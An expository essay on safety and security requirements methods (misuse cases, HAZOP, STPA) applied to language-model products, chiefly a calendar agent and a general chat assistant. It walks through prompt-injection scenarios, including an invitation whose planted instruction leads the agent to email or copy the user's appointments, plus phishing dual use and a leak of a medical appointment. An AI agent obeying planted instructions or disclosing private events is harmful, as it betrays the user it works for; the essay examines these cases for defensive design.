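# Misuse cases, HAZOP and STPA as ways of finding the hazards of language models

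## What negative requirements are and why language models test them

A negative requirement states what a system must not do or must not allow. Most requirements that software engineers write state what a system must do, such as that a payroll program shall pay staff on the last working day. A system can meet all of these and still hurt someone, so safety and security engineers have developed methods for finding the negative requirements that nobody thought to write. The best-known methods fall into three families. Misuse cases are short accounts of how somebody could use a system to do harm. In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a method from the chemical industry, a team pairs parts of a design with words such as NO and MORE to suggest how the plant might depart from what was intended. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which grew out of work at MIT, starts from the harm and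 works back to the commands that could cause it.

All of these methods need a description of what the system is for, but language models often come without one.

### Requirements, losses and hazards

*Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025) gives "requirement" three meanings: a need that a stakeholder perceives, a capability or property that a system shall have, and the written record of either. A stakeholder is anyone who influences the requirements or whom the system affects. A requirement for a clinic's booking website might read, "When a patient confirms a slot, the site shall email a confirmation within one minute."

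The intended function is what the designers say the system is for, in enough detail to tell success from failure. For the website it could be "patients book, move and cancel appointments with the clinic's doctors". "Help patients" would be too vague, because no test could show that the site had failed to do so.

The terms "loss" and "hazard" come from the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as death, injury or a leak of sensitive information. For the clinic, a loss would be a patient's employer learning the diagnosis. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. In the handbook's example of a nuclear plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material, while the wind and the location of the nearest town determine whether anyone dies. Engineers can influence the release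 but not the wind. On the clinic's booking site, the hazard is that one patient's records appear on another patient's screen. The other patient will usually close the page and forget it, but the loss occurs if that person is the first patient's employer.

Leveson and Thomas turn a hazard into a requirement by inverting it, which here gives the requirement that the site must not show a patient's records to anyone except that patient and the clinic's staff. Voas and Laplante (2010), in *Effectively Defining "Shall Not" Requirements*, use "negative requirements" and "hazards" to mean the same thing, and call the search for them "hazard mining". The two are worth distinguishing because one hazard may call for several prohibitions, and one prohibition may deal with several hazards.

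A negative requirement need not contain the word "not". Leveson and Thomas invert "aircraft violate minimum separation standards" into a rule that aircraft must satisfy those standards. INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, prefers this positive wording. Its *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023) has a rule against "not", for two reasons. The word implies "not ever", which no test can verify in a finite time, and the number of things a system should not do is very large. So "shall not fail" becomes "shall have an availability of at least 95%", and "shall not contain mercury" becomes a ceiling on exposure. INCOSE accepts "not" when it can be checked without ambiguity, as with "shall not be red" once the writer has said which shades count as red.

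Rewriting a prohibition as a percentage target permits some breaches. An office can tolerate a printer with 95% availability, even though it may be out of action for 18 days a year. But a rule that 95% of a clinic's emails must be free of other people's diagnoses would allow one email in twenty to disclose them, and a single disclosure is the loss the prohibition was meant to prevent.

### What a negative requirement is not

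Negative requirements are easily confused with non-functional requirements because the names are similar. Glinz (2007), in *On Non-Functional Requirements*, reported that the field still had no consensus on what "non-functional requirement" meant after more than twenty years of use. His current glossary applies the term to quality requirements, such as speed and reliability, and to constraints on the solution. Functional requirements, by contrast, concern a result or behaviour that a function shall provide. A requirement is negative if it forbids something, so a negative requirement can be functional or non-functional. For example, "The site shall not send a reminder for a cancelled appointment" is negative and functional, while "The page shall load in two seconds" is non-functional but forbids nothing. The requirements consultant Ian Alexander observes in *Misuse Cases Help to Elicit Non-Functional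 Requirements* that thinking about misuse tends to yield security and safety requirements, which engineers usually classify as non-functional. These often become functions when specified in more detail; for example, the requirement that a car be secure becomes a requirement for a lock.

Unlike a negative requirement, a usage policy binds people rather than the product. When a provider forbids its customers to write fraudulent emails with its chatbot, the remedy for a breach is to close the account. The corresponding negative requirement is that the chatbot must not write such emails, and a chatbot that does is defective, whatever the customer agreed to. INCOSE discourages the word "not" in requirements, but it also puts part of this burden on the system. Its account of validation includes a check that the system does not enable unintended users to use it in unintended ways.

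### A calendar agent and a chat assistant

A language model is a program that developers train on enormous amounts of text until it can plausibly continue almost any text. They then train it further to answer requests in ordinary language. They don't write its behaviour line by line, so no specification settles in advance what it will do with a given sentence.

A tool-using agent is a language model that can also act through other software. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in each round, the model plans and decides whether to call a tool, such as a search engine or an email program. If it calls one, the result goes back into the model's input for the next round, where it can influence which tool the model picks next and what input the model gives that tool. Doshi and colleagues see the main danger in these combinations of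 calls, more than in any single call.

Doshi and colleagues give the example of a calendar agent meant to resolve scheduling conflicts automatically after each edit to a user's calendar. It has three tools, for listing all events with their details, changing an event and sending an email. A user adds an "STD treatment appointment" for noon the next day. The agent finds a work meeting with Bob at the same time and offers to move it to three o'clock. When the user agrees, the agent moves the meeting and notifies the colleagues in an email that reveals the medical appointment. Doshi and colleagues invented this case to illustrate the problem, so it isn't evidence of how often such leaks happen. The leak requires no attacker or broken tool. It results from reading the calendar and then sending a notice about the meeting, each of which is harmless on its own.

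The other system is a chat assistant, a general-purpose language model that responds to any request. The same person may ask it to draft a will, explain a rash, correct some code and imitate a dead poet. Its users, rather than its makers, decide its tasks with each message. Doshi and colleagues exclude general-purpose agents because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for such a wide scope.

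### Three ways to negate a function

"Negating" what a system is for can mean that the function fails or goes wrong, as when the calendar agent moves the meeting to three in the morning, deletes an important event or fails to tell Bob. HAZOP starts from such departures from the design. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, groups it with other older tools based on the assumption that accidents come from failing components, or from deviations that make components fail.

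A function can also work correctly and serve a hostile purpose. For example, an outsider might send the user a calendar invitation whose description contains an instruction to forward next week's appointments to an outside address. The agent reads the event, as it should, and then uses its ability to send email to carry out the instruction. Doshi and colleagues mention a similar case on the code-hosting site GitHub, where planted instructions led an agent to read a private repository and publish its contents. Misuse cases start from such an opponent. Alexander defines a misuse case as a goal that an agent hostile to the system desires, and compares the analysis to working out Black's best move in a game. He also applies the idea to accidents by treating icy weather as if it "intended" to make a car skid.

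A function can also work as intended, with nobody meaning any harm, and still produce a harmful result because of the context, as with the medical appointment. Leveson argues that in most losses involving software, the program does exactly what its developers intended, but the behaviour is unsafe in the larger system around it. Her example is the explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant, where features that the designers had deliberately included in the control software made the reaction harder for the operators to control. STPA addresses this possibility most directly of the three methods, though it starts from losses and hazards of any cause. The *STPA Handbook* warns analysts not to assume that the specified functions are safe, and gives the example of an aircraft that flies into the ground under full control, a hazard that a search for technical failures may miss. Leveson created STPA, so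 her verdict on competing methods needs independent support, but the gap she describes is easy to see in the calendar agent.

Car safety standards draw similar distinctions. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers cars whose intended functions are inadequate. It leaves faults to a separate series, ISO 26262, and excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse. Its categories match the three senses only roughly, because it also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse and parts that are not broken but perform too poorly for the job, such as a camera that fails to distinguish a lorry from the sky.

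With language models, that last kind of trouble is the normal kind. When a model misjudges whether an appointment is private, there is usually no faulty part, so whether the result counts as a malfunction depends on the wording of the intended function. If the calendar agent's job is to resolve conflicts and notify the participants, it did its job in an unlucky context when it sent the email about the clinic, but if the job is to do so "without revealing private information", the same email is a failure.

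Whether the chat assistant's answer is hazardous often depends on who reads it, not on its wording. The assistant might give the same sentence, stating the correct adult dose of a painkiller, to a careful patient, a poisoner and the parent of a feverish toddler. The model may never receive the information that distinguishes these readers.

### Never and eventually

Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements from their example, then turn them into rules that software can enforce. The user values privacy, so notification emails must contain only the event's essential details, and no private information unless the user has authorised it. The other attendees value timely news, so the agent must notify them promptly whenever it changes an event.

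Computer scientists would call the privacy rule a safety property. They would call the duty to notify a liveness property if it had no time limit. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the exact definitions. It treats one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that comply with it.

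- P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a point after which no continuation can put things right. In symbols, if σ is not in P, then there is some i such that σᵢβ is not in P for any continuation β, where σᵢ stands for the first i states of σ.
- P is a liveness property if no finite beginning is ever beyond rescue: for every finite sequence α there is some continuation β such that αβ is in P.

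The privacy rule is a safety property because once the email about the clinic has reached Bob, nothing the agent does later can undo it. Without a deadline, the duty to tell Bob about the new time is a liveness property, because an agent that has not yet told him can always still do so. A deadline of five minutes makes this duty a safety property too, because the agent has definitely failed if it hasn't told him by then. The word "promptly" doesn't specify when the agent has failed. Safety in this sense need not involve injury, and Alpern and Schneider's examples include serving requests in the order they arrive. They also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so any requirement on the agent can be split into something it must never do and something it must eventually do.

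The definitions also make INCOSE's objection more precise. No number of good emails can prove that a system will always follow the privacy rule, though a single bad one proves that it doesn't. A liveness property is even harder to test, because no finite run can show that it has been violated. INCOSE warns against both "never" and "eventually" in the summary sheet for its *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023).

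Another weakness of a list of banned actions is that a system can satisfy it by doing nothing. In the newsletter Computer Things, the software writer Hillel Wayne says that such a system satisfies every safety property, which is slightly too strong because an idle system would miss a deadline to reply. A calendar agent without its email tool leaks nothing by email, and a chat assistant that refuses every request never helps a poisoner. Neither is much use, which is why the duty to notify is needed as well as the privacy rule, even though every notification is another chance to break that rule.

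The formal definition assumes that someone can recognise the bad event when it occurs, and this is the assumption that language models make hardest to meet. Alpern and Schneider had in mind events that a program can detect, such as two processes entering a protected stretch of code at once, but deciding whether information is private requires a judgement about meaning. Doshi and colleagues note that a second language model, set to screen outgoing emails, might fail to see that an appointment's title is sensitive, or might block a harmless message.

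It is unrealistic to expect a complete list of prohibitions. Alexander calls neutralising all possible threats "wishful thinking" and says it cannot be a requirement. The useful question is what proportion of a calendar agent's or chat assistant's failures people can write down in advance by negating what the system is for.

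## Misuse cases and abuse cases

Software teams often write requirements as use cases. A use case is a short account of one complete exchange between a system and somebody outside it, called an actor. For example, a customer puts a card into a cash machine, types a PIN, reads the balance and takes the card back. Abuse cases and misuse cases keep this format but describe exchanges that end in harm.

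### Two versions of one idea

Abuse cases came before misuse cases, and McDermott and Fox (1999) described them in *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*. They wrote for developers who had to build security features but were not security specialists and found the specialists' mathematical models hard to follow. They define an abuse case as a complete interaction between a system and one or more actors that harms the system, an actor or a stakeholder. The harm has to occur, so an intruder who learns the key to an encrypted conversation has not completed an abuse case until they do harm with it, for example by posting it on a public website.

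"Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis" uses the example of an online laboratory where students practise breaking into computers and defending them. It profiles each attacker by resources, skills and objectives. A "Script Kiddie" works alone with other people's tools and spends about 24 hours on a target, while a "Nazgul", named after Tolkien's ringwraiths, has an organisation's budget and up to 90 days. Designers later use these profiles when they try to "refute" each abuse case by arguing that the system prevents it. A 40-bit encryption key might be enough to refute a Script Kiddie's attack but not a Nazgul's. Each abuse case also gives the range of privileges that the attacker might abuse, from the minimum the attack needs to the most that the designers intend to deal with.

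Misuse cases followed in 2000, introduced by Sindre and Opdahl, two researchers at Norwegian universities whose first paper did not mention abuse cases. In *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases* (2001), they call a misuse case the inverse of a use case, "a function that the system should not allow". Both are completed sequences of actions, but a use case gives the user something of value, while a misuse case causes a loss. Their 2005 definition, quoted in Røstad's *An extended misuse case notation*, adds that the person who starts the sequence may do so "intentionally or inadvertently".

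Abuse cases and misuse cases differ mainly in what the analyst draws and writes down. McDermott and Fox keep abuse cases in separate diagrams and describe the attacker in detail. Sindre and Opdahl draw use and misuse cases in one diagram, so the reader can see which function is under attack. They also write more about the steps of the attack and possible countermeasures.

### Notation, template and procedure

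In a misuse case diagram, ovals stand for functions and stick figures for people. Hostile people, called misusers, and their misuse cases appear in inverted colours. An arrow marked "threatens" runs from a misuse case to the use case it endangers, and an arrow marked "mitigates" runs from a protective use case to the misuse case it counters. Sindre and Opdahl originally used "prevents" and "detects", and later took "threatens" and "mitigates" from Ian Alexander. Røstad prefers "mitigates" because a countermeasure seldom removes a threat entirely.

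A third arrow, "includes", connects a misuse case to an ordinary use case that the misuser exploits. In Sindre and Opdahl's example of an online shop, a crook can flood the system through its normal functions. They consider this relation important because people can carry out many threats largely by using a system as designed.

The diagram is only an overview, and most of the information belongs in a text template. Its fields include the misuser's profile, the basic path of the attack, the preconditions, the worst-case outcome and the "capture points" where the system could prevent or detect the misuse. In the shop example, a crook obtains the system operator's password, and one precondition is that the operator can log on over the network. Listing the preconditions helps an analyst find ones to remove. If the operator can't log on remotely, for example, the crook has no reason to try to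 steal the password from the network.

The template also separates the misuse the customer does not want, which is a requirement, from the means of preventing it, which is a design decision. Sindre and Opdahl say this lets analysts capture requirements in "negative space" without committing too early to a particular lock or password rule.

Their full procedure has five steps:

1. Identify the system's critical assets.
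2. Set security goals for each asset.
3. Identify threats to each goal, by asking who might want to cause harm.
4. Analyse the risk that each threat poses.
5. Define security requirements that answer the risks.

Sindre and Opdahl put the ordinary use cases first because "if there is nothing to use, there is nothing to misuse".

### Threat and countermeasure

Attackers often respond to a countermeasure with a new attack, so one pass through the procedure is rarely enough. *Misuse Cases* (Alexander, 2003) uses car theft as an example. The driver wants to drive, and a thief threatens this by stealing the car, so the designers add a lock. The thief then breaks in and short-circuits the ignition, so the designers lock the transmission or require a digital code from the key. The digital code adds a software requirement to a design that began with a door lock.

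Each new part can also make new attacks possible, so designers could go on alternating between threats and countermeasures indefinitely. In practice they stop when another countermeasure would cost more than it is worth. Security can even threaten the system's purpose, as in Alexander's example of a web portal with controls so strict that frustrated customers go elsewhere. He records such trade-offs with arrows marked "aggravates" and "conflicts with".

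Alexander treats icy weather as a hostile agent, which extends the method to failures that nobody intends and, in this case, yields a requirement for traction control. Software bugs, radio interference and a novice operator confused by the screen can all be treated the same way. He defends the metaphor by arguing that people evolved to judge one another's hostile intentions and that engineers may as well use the skill. *Misuse Cases for Identifying System Dependability Threats* (Sindre and Opdahl, 2008) also takes the method beyond security, and van Deursen and Cannegieter use the term "confuse case" for mistakes by confused users.

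The calendar agent's leak of a medical appointment shows the limits of the villain metaphor. An analyst could draw an "indiscreet notifier" that threatens the use case "notify attendees", but only after suspecting that a notice might repeat something private. Alexander himself observes that traditional failure analysis does not help with failures that nobody has imagined. An imaginary villain helps with these only if it prompts somebody to think of a failure they had not already considered.

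### Two misuse cases for the calendar agent

The procedure works well on the calendar agent, which has few ordinary use cases: finding a conflict, moving an event and notifying the attendees. Its assets are the details of the user's events, the accuracy of the calendar and the trust people place in emails sent in the user's name. The security goal for the first asset is that only people invited to an event learn about it.

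Outsiders who can send the user an invitation might want to defeat that goal, and so might colleagues who already share meetings with the user. The table fills in part of the template for one misuse case from each group. Both cases assume that an incoming invitation appears in the calendar and triggers the agent.

| Field | Harvest appointments | Probe for appointments |
|---|---|---|
| Misuser | An outsider who knows the user's email address | A curious colleague |
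| Functions used | Read events, send email | Resolve a conflict, notify attendees |
| Basic path | The outsider sends an invitation whose description tells the agent to email next week's events to another address, and the agent complies | The colleague requests a meeting at noon, and the agent moves it and explains what it clashed with |
| Precondition | The model reads strangers' text alongside the user's private events | Notices may give reasons |
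| Worst case | A stranger knows where the user will be all week | The colleague learns of a job interview or an illness |
| Requirement | The agent must not email anyone who is not on the guest list of the event it has just changed | A notice must not contain anything about an event other than the one that changed |

An outsider can attempt the harvest from anywhere, and it could lead to a burglary or worse, so it deserves priority. The probe, though, needs no technical skill and would work on a human secretary who talked too freely.

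Alexander's alternation shows why the agent needs both requirements. Suppose the developers adopt only the rule about recipients. The outsider is on the guest list of the meeting he proposed, so he changes his planted instruction to tell the agent to put the appointments in the notice about that meeting. Adding the rule about content blocks this. He then tells the agent to copy the appointments into the description of his own meeting, which the calendar program shares with everyone invited. Neither rule prevents this, because it involves no email. The developers need a third requirement, that the agent may change an event's time but not its description.

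Even a discreet notice reveals that the user is busy, so a colleague could extend the probe by requesting a meeting for every hour of the week to learn which hours are free. The agent could ask the user for permission after the third such request, but Doshi and colleagues point out that people who see too many confirmation requests stop paying attention to them. Many offices show everyone's free and busy hours anyway, so the user's employer might reasonably accept this threat.

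### The chat assistant and dual use

The same procedure is hard to apply to the chat assistant, whose assets include anything an answer could help someone damage, such as a stranger's savings or health. The assistant's only fixed use case is "answer a request". Every harmful request includes that use case, so the arrows in the diagram no longer distinguish one harmful request from another.

A team can divide the use case into smaller ones, such as drafting letters, explaining medicines and correcting code. This yields sensible misuse cases, such as a fraudster asking for a letter in the style of a bank. But the smaller use cases are only the team's guesses about what people will ask for. Attacker profiles also become less stable. McDermott and Fox could assume that their Script Kiddie had limited skills, but an assistant that writes working attack programs can make such an attacker more capable.

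A harder problem is dual use, where the same output can serve a legitimate purpose or a harmful one. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a company's travel agent, built on a large language model (LLM), for a hypothetical phishing email to use in security testing. Companies send fake phishing emails to train their staff, and a trainer would want the same text as a fraudster. Writing a persuasive email is a legitimate function, so the analyst would have to negate the fraudster's aim, which is not a property of the system.

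Older misuse cases usually involved behavior the system could detect. In the online laboratory, McDermott and Fox gave the malicious student a separate role from the honest one, even if the same person might play both, because the malicious student did something different, such as copying another student's work. A trainer and a fraudster who ask a language model for a phishing email make the same request and receive the same answer, and they act differently only after the conversation is over. By McDermott and Fox's definition, the phishing email is not yet an abuse case, just as the stolen key was not. The abuse case is complete when a victim suffers harm, and by then the developers can no longer intervene.

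Hospitals have long faced a milder version of this problem. Røstad describes patient record systems that let staff override the normal access controls in an emergency, when there is no time to register the patient on the right ward. A nosy employee can use the same override, but the hospital can't remove it without endangering patients, so Røstad's countermeasures are auditing and training. These work because the hospital knows its employees and can discipline them, but the provider of a chat assistant may know little about a user beyond an email address.

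A requirement can forbid a dual-use output to everybody, including those with honest uses for it. This is easiest when the output has hardly any honest uses. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open-weight language model, separates help with sexual abuse, notably of children, from dual-use concerns, and describes the uses it tests as clearly illegitimate. A total ban on writing phishing emails is harder to justify, because security trainers would lose a useful service and a fraudster could probably write the email himself.

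Another way is to look for evidence of the user's aim. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* recommends watching for users who keep rewording a refused request, and for sudden changes of topic. This could catch a clumsy or persistent fraudster, but not one who asks once with a plausible story.

Developers can also make the answer depend on who is asking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and vetted uses. The requirement then becomes "must not give this help to an unvetted user", which a tester can check. However, honest people without credentials are denied the help, and a vetted user can still lie.

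Finally, a developer can set a limit on the total harm without judging every request correctly. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches a structured argument that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above some threshold. This is weaker than a prohibition because it tolerates some successful misuse. It is also more realistic for dual-use requests, since no rule about the wording of an answer can separate the trainer from the fraudster.

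### Orphan misuses

The notation for misuse cases allows an analyst to draw an oval labelled only "hacking". In *An Anti-Pattern for Misuse Cases*, Dashti and Radomirović (2018) call a misuse case an "orphan" if it includes none of the system's own use cases. Some orphans are technical attacks that would threaten almost any program, such as a buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends more data than a program has reserved space for. Others are so general that the remedy only restates the problem, such as "check money laundering" as the remedy for "launder money". Dashti and Radomirović find orphans throughout the published literature, including in papers by Sindre and Opdahl, by Røstad and by Alexander.

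Their own example is the website of a political party, which rejects an email address that is already registered. An adversary enters a public figure's address and learns from the error message that this person has an account. To prevent this, the site can show the same response whether or not the address is registered, and email the details to that address. Anybody could then use the site to pester strangers with email, so it must also limit how many messages it sends to each address. A general list of attacks would not include this misuse, because it follows from how this particular site registers people.

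Dashti and Radomirović also consider whether an attack would still make sense if people did the same job with pen and paper. A clerk at the party's office could still reveal who is a member, but database commands written on a paper form would have no effect. *Defining Security Requirements Through Misuse Actions* similarly distinguishes an attacker's goal from a low-level means to it, such as a buffer overflow.

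By this standard, many entries in lists of threats to language models are orphans. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) lists threats to an application that uses a model in the cloud, including impersonating the server, extracting secret keys from the app and exploiting flaws in the operating system. The same entries would suit a banking app. *LLM Threat Atlas* (2026), from the security company Intrinsec, includes data leaks through logs and attacks on suppliers' software, which are just as general. Its entry on the abuse of tools is closer to a real misuse case because it mentions functions such as sending emails and creating tickets. But it describes the weakness as a lack of "robust policy gating", and adding such gating is a vacuous remedy until somebody writes the policy. For the calendar agent, that policy could start with the two requirements in the table.

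Prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that a model will read, is harder to classify. OWASP, a non-profit software security organisation, lists it first in its Top 10 for LLM applications. A competent human secretary would not send the boss's diary to a stranger because of an instruction in an invitation, which suggests that injection belongs to the technology and not to the task. But the risk arises when developers decide to let a language model read strangers' text and act on private data. They often make that decision before they write any requirements, and a reviewer can't undo it later by correcting the code. Injection therefore belongs in the analysis, as long as the analyst attaches it to a function, as in the harvesting case.

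The rule against orphans causes a more serious problem for the travel agent. Writing a phishing email involves none of the agent's intended functions, such as finding flights or booking hotels, so Dashti and Radomirović's definition would make this misuse an orphan. The rule does little harm with conventional booking software, which cannot write phishing emails, but a travel agent built on a language model can write them because the model has abilities that the designers never listed. To catch such misuses, an analyst has to add "reply to anything the user types" to the use cases, however unwelcome that addition is. The travel agent then has the same problem as the chat assistant, unless its developers restrict what it can say.

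Even a remedy that sounds specific may not fit the system. *The Right Tool for the Job* (2026) considers a personnel chatbot that invents a fact about an employee. A common privacy measure lets employees inspect and correct the records their employer holds, but here there is no record to correct, because the chatbot made up the statement as it replied.

Starting from actual applications seems to help. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026) built its catalogue of privacy threats from two cases, a chatbot and an agentic assistant, and found that 40% of its concrete examples applied beyond those domains. The other 60% were therefore specific to a kind of application, though not necessarily to one product's functions. There is less evidence for the rule against orphans. Dashti and Radomirović report that their students stopped reciting the names of attacks once every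 misuse case had to include a use case, but they leave testing the rule in industry to future work. They still think lists of known attacks belong in testing and code inspection.

### Reasonably foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses "misuse" in a different sense. Article 3 defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The intended purpose is whatever the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of both intended use and such misuse.

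Such misuse need not be hostile. A manager might use the calendar agent's record of moved meetings to decide which employees are unreliable. This use departs from the agent's purpose, and a provider could have predicted it, but the manager may think he is being fair. A misuse case can describe an attack that no provider could reasonably have foreseen, and the attack can stay within the system's intended functions. A misuse case must also end in harm, which the legal definition does not require.

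*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), in a worksheet about an imaginary chatbot, separates malicious use from "improper use", where somebody relies on the chatbot for professional work without properly reviewing the output, and from "unanticipated use", a plausible use that the developer failed to anticipate. The Act's term can cover all three. Providers are not excused for failing to think of a use that they reasonably should have foreseen.

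The test depends on the stated purpose, so if a provider advertises a chat assistant for every kind of task, few uses count as departures from that purpose. A purpose described as "help with writing" might even cover the fraudster's fake bank letter, unless the provider's documents exclude fraud.

Article 9 does not apply yet. The Act's first prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and its duties for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk rules, which include Article 9, were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A calendar agent that only moves meetings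 is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one sold for evaluating employees probably would.

### Use on language model products

Few published examples from 2025 and 2026 apply misuse or abuse cases to language model products. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 355 papers on building and maintaining agents. Requirements work makes up the smallest share of the contributions. The review summarises eight approaches to requirements, and none is a misuse or abuse case. The nearest are the method that Doshi and colleagues adapted from STPA, and a catalogue called AI-ZTMM, which turns known threats into 31 requirements for an organisation's controls. Eleven experts reviewed the catalogue, but nobody has tested whether the controls work.

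Developers who do analyse hostile use tend to choose threat modelling, which usually starts from a diagram of the system's components and the data passing between them. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) checked three such methods against the OWASP list. None covered the leak of a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and they gave limited support for threats that involve agents. A misuse case for an agent might help fill that gap because it starts from what the agent does for people. Researchers have also asked language models to write misuse cases, but for other software.

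Misuse cases were uncommon even before language models. Van Deursen and Cannegieter note that abuse, misuse and confuse cases are still not in common use, despite their age and benefits. Difficulty is probably not the reason. *Industrial experiences with Misuse Cases* (2005), a master's thesis based on workshops and interviews with one software team, found the method easy to learn and the results good for the time spent. Only a controlled comparison could show whether the team would have found more threats with another method. Since most teams never adopted misuse cases for ordinary software either, the lack of published examples for language models is weak evidence that the method suits them badly.

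## HAZOP guide words

A HAZOP begins with the system's design. Its team applies short words called guide words, such as NO and MORE, to each part of the design. Misuse cases begin instead with somebody who wants to cause harm, so an analyst who can't imagine that person may miss the hazard.

### From chemical plants to an international standard

*Automation for HAZOP study* (Elhosary and Moselhi, 2024) traces the method to the mid-1960s, when engineers at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries developed an early version. H. G. Lawley published the first work on it in 1974, the year an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 workers. Lawley wrote for an industry whose new processes had become too complex to examine one piece of equipment at a time. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the current international standard, *Hazard and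 operability studies (HAZOP studies)*, in 2016, replacing a 2001 edition. The method has since spread well beyond chemistry, and the standard's worked examples include train protection and emergency planning.

A HAZOP team first divides the plant into nodes, which are sections with definite boundaries, such as the pipe between a tank and a reactor. Each node has a design intention, which is what the designers want to happen there. The pipe, for instance, might be meant to carry 50 litres of solvent a minute at 20°C. The properties that the intention fixes, such as flow and temperature, are the node's attributes. The team pairs each attribute with each guide word and uses every pair that makes sense to identify a possible deviation from the design intention. For example, pairing MORE with temperature gives the deviation in which the solvent is hotter than 20°C.

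The team records each deviation on a worksheet, along with its possible causes, its consequences and the safeguards that could prevent, detect or limit it. If the safeguards aren't enough, the team recommends a change. *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (Pumfrey, 1999) reproduces part of a worksheet by the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz for a plant that pumps a hydrocarbon from storage through a settling tank to a reactor. NONE paired with flow gives "no flow", which may happen because the storage area has run out of hydrocarbon. The reactor then loses its feed, and polymer forms in a heat exchanger. Kletz recommends better communication with the storage area and a low-level alarm on the settling tank. MORE paired with flow gives "more flow", which could happen if somebody bypasses a control valve by mistake, and the tank overfills. The remedies include a high-level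 alarm and a procedure for locking the bypass.

Some teams used to write down only the dangerous deviations. Pumfrey says that in most studies the team now records every deviation it discusses and gives a reason for each one it dismisses. A reader can then tell a deviation that the team judged harmless from one that it never considered.

*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) lists eleven guide words adapted from the 2001 edition of the standard. The table gives their meanings, with examples from a chemical plant.

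| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NO | Nothing intended happens, and nothing else does either | No liquid flows |
| MORE | A quantity is higher than intended | The pressure is too high |
| LESS | A quantity is lower than intended | The temperature is too low |
| AS WELL AS | Everything intended happens, and so does something else | Water enters along with the oil |
| PART OF | Only some of what the designers intended happens | A mixture lacks one ingredient |
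| REVERSE | The logical opposite happens | Liquid flows backwards |
| OTHER THAN | Nothing intended happens, but something quite different does | The pipe carries the wrong chemical |
| EARLY | Something happens too soon by the clock | A valve opens at 8:50 instead of 9:00 |
| LATE | Something happens too late by the clock | Cooling starts ten minutes late |
| BEFORE | Something happens too soon in a sequence | The heater comes on before the tank is full |
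| AFTER | Something happens too late in a sequence | The stirrer starts after the reaction has begun |

MORE and LESS apply only to things that can be measured on a scale, and REVERSE applies only to an intention that has an opposite. These guide words therefore often can't be applied to a paragraph of text the way they can to the flow in a pipe.

### Guide words for software

Pumfrey developed a version of HAZOP called Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), which examines the information passing between parts of a computer system. Its five guide words are OMISSION (a message never arrives), COMMISSION (a message arrives when none should), EARLY, LATE and VALUE (a message carries the wrong information).

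SHARD began with much more precise wording. Pumfrey made a table of phrases, such as "stuck at 1" and "old data", for each combination of data type and communication method. When a team of five tried this approach on an aircraft system, the phrases often did not fit, so the team had to revise the table and go back over finished pages. Unfamiliar diagrams also slowed the work. In two days the team analysed only seven flows of information, though it confirmed a suspected hazard that an earlier analysis had not described. Its members said they would have preferred a few general words, and Pumfrey concluded that the main purpose of a guide word is to start a discussion.

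Four of SHARD's five words concern whether or when a message arrives, and the fifth, VALUE, covers everything about its content. This works well for a sensor reading, which is wrong by some amount, but less well for a telephone exchange, where, as Pumfrey notes, nobody can study the precise effects of garbling a caller's words. He advises treating the conversation as a single item and assuming that it is a call to the emergency services. A language model's output is more like the conversation than the sensor reading, but treating it as a single item would hide its most important hazards, which lie in the meaning of the words.

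Guiochet's method, HAZOP-UML, takes its attributes from diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for drawing how software behaves. It applies guide words to the conditions of each use case, to the messages between people and the system, and to changes between operating modes. One of Guiochet's case studies is MIRAS, a robotic walker that helps frail patients stand up. One condition of the standing-up use case is that the robot is in front of the patient. If NO is applied to that condition, the patient tries to stand while the robot is out of position, and may fall. The use case has nine conditions and six guide words apply to each, which gives 54 possible deviations for one function.

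Guiochet reports results for three robots. PHRIENDS and SAPHARI are both robot arms on mobile bases that work near people in factories.

| Project | Conditions | Messages | Mode changes | Total deviations examined | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHRIENDS | 297 | 1,397 | not analysed | 1,694 | 21 |
| MIRAS | 317 | 676 | 215 | 1,208 | 16 |
| SAPHARI | 324 | 2,196 | not analysed | 2,520 | 28 |

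Each study took less than half a month of one person's work. The analysts could interpret only 768 of the 1,694 deviations for PHRIENDS and 152 of the 2,520 for SAPHARI. Guiochet describes the projects as nearly equal in complexity, so the difference may be largely due to the analysts. Even so, the SAPHARI analysis produced the longest list of hazards. Several deviations often lead to the same hazard, so an analyst may miss few hazards by skipping some of them.

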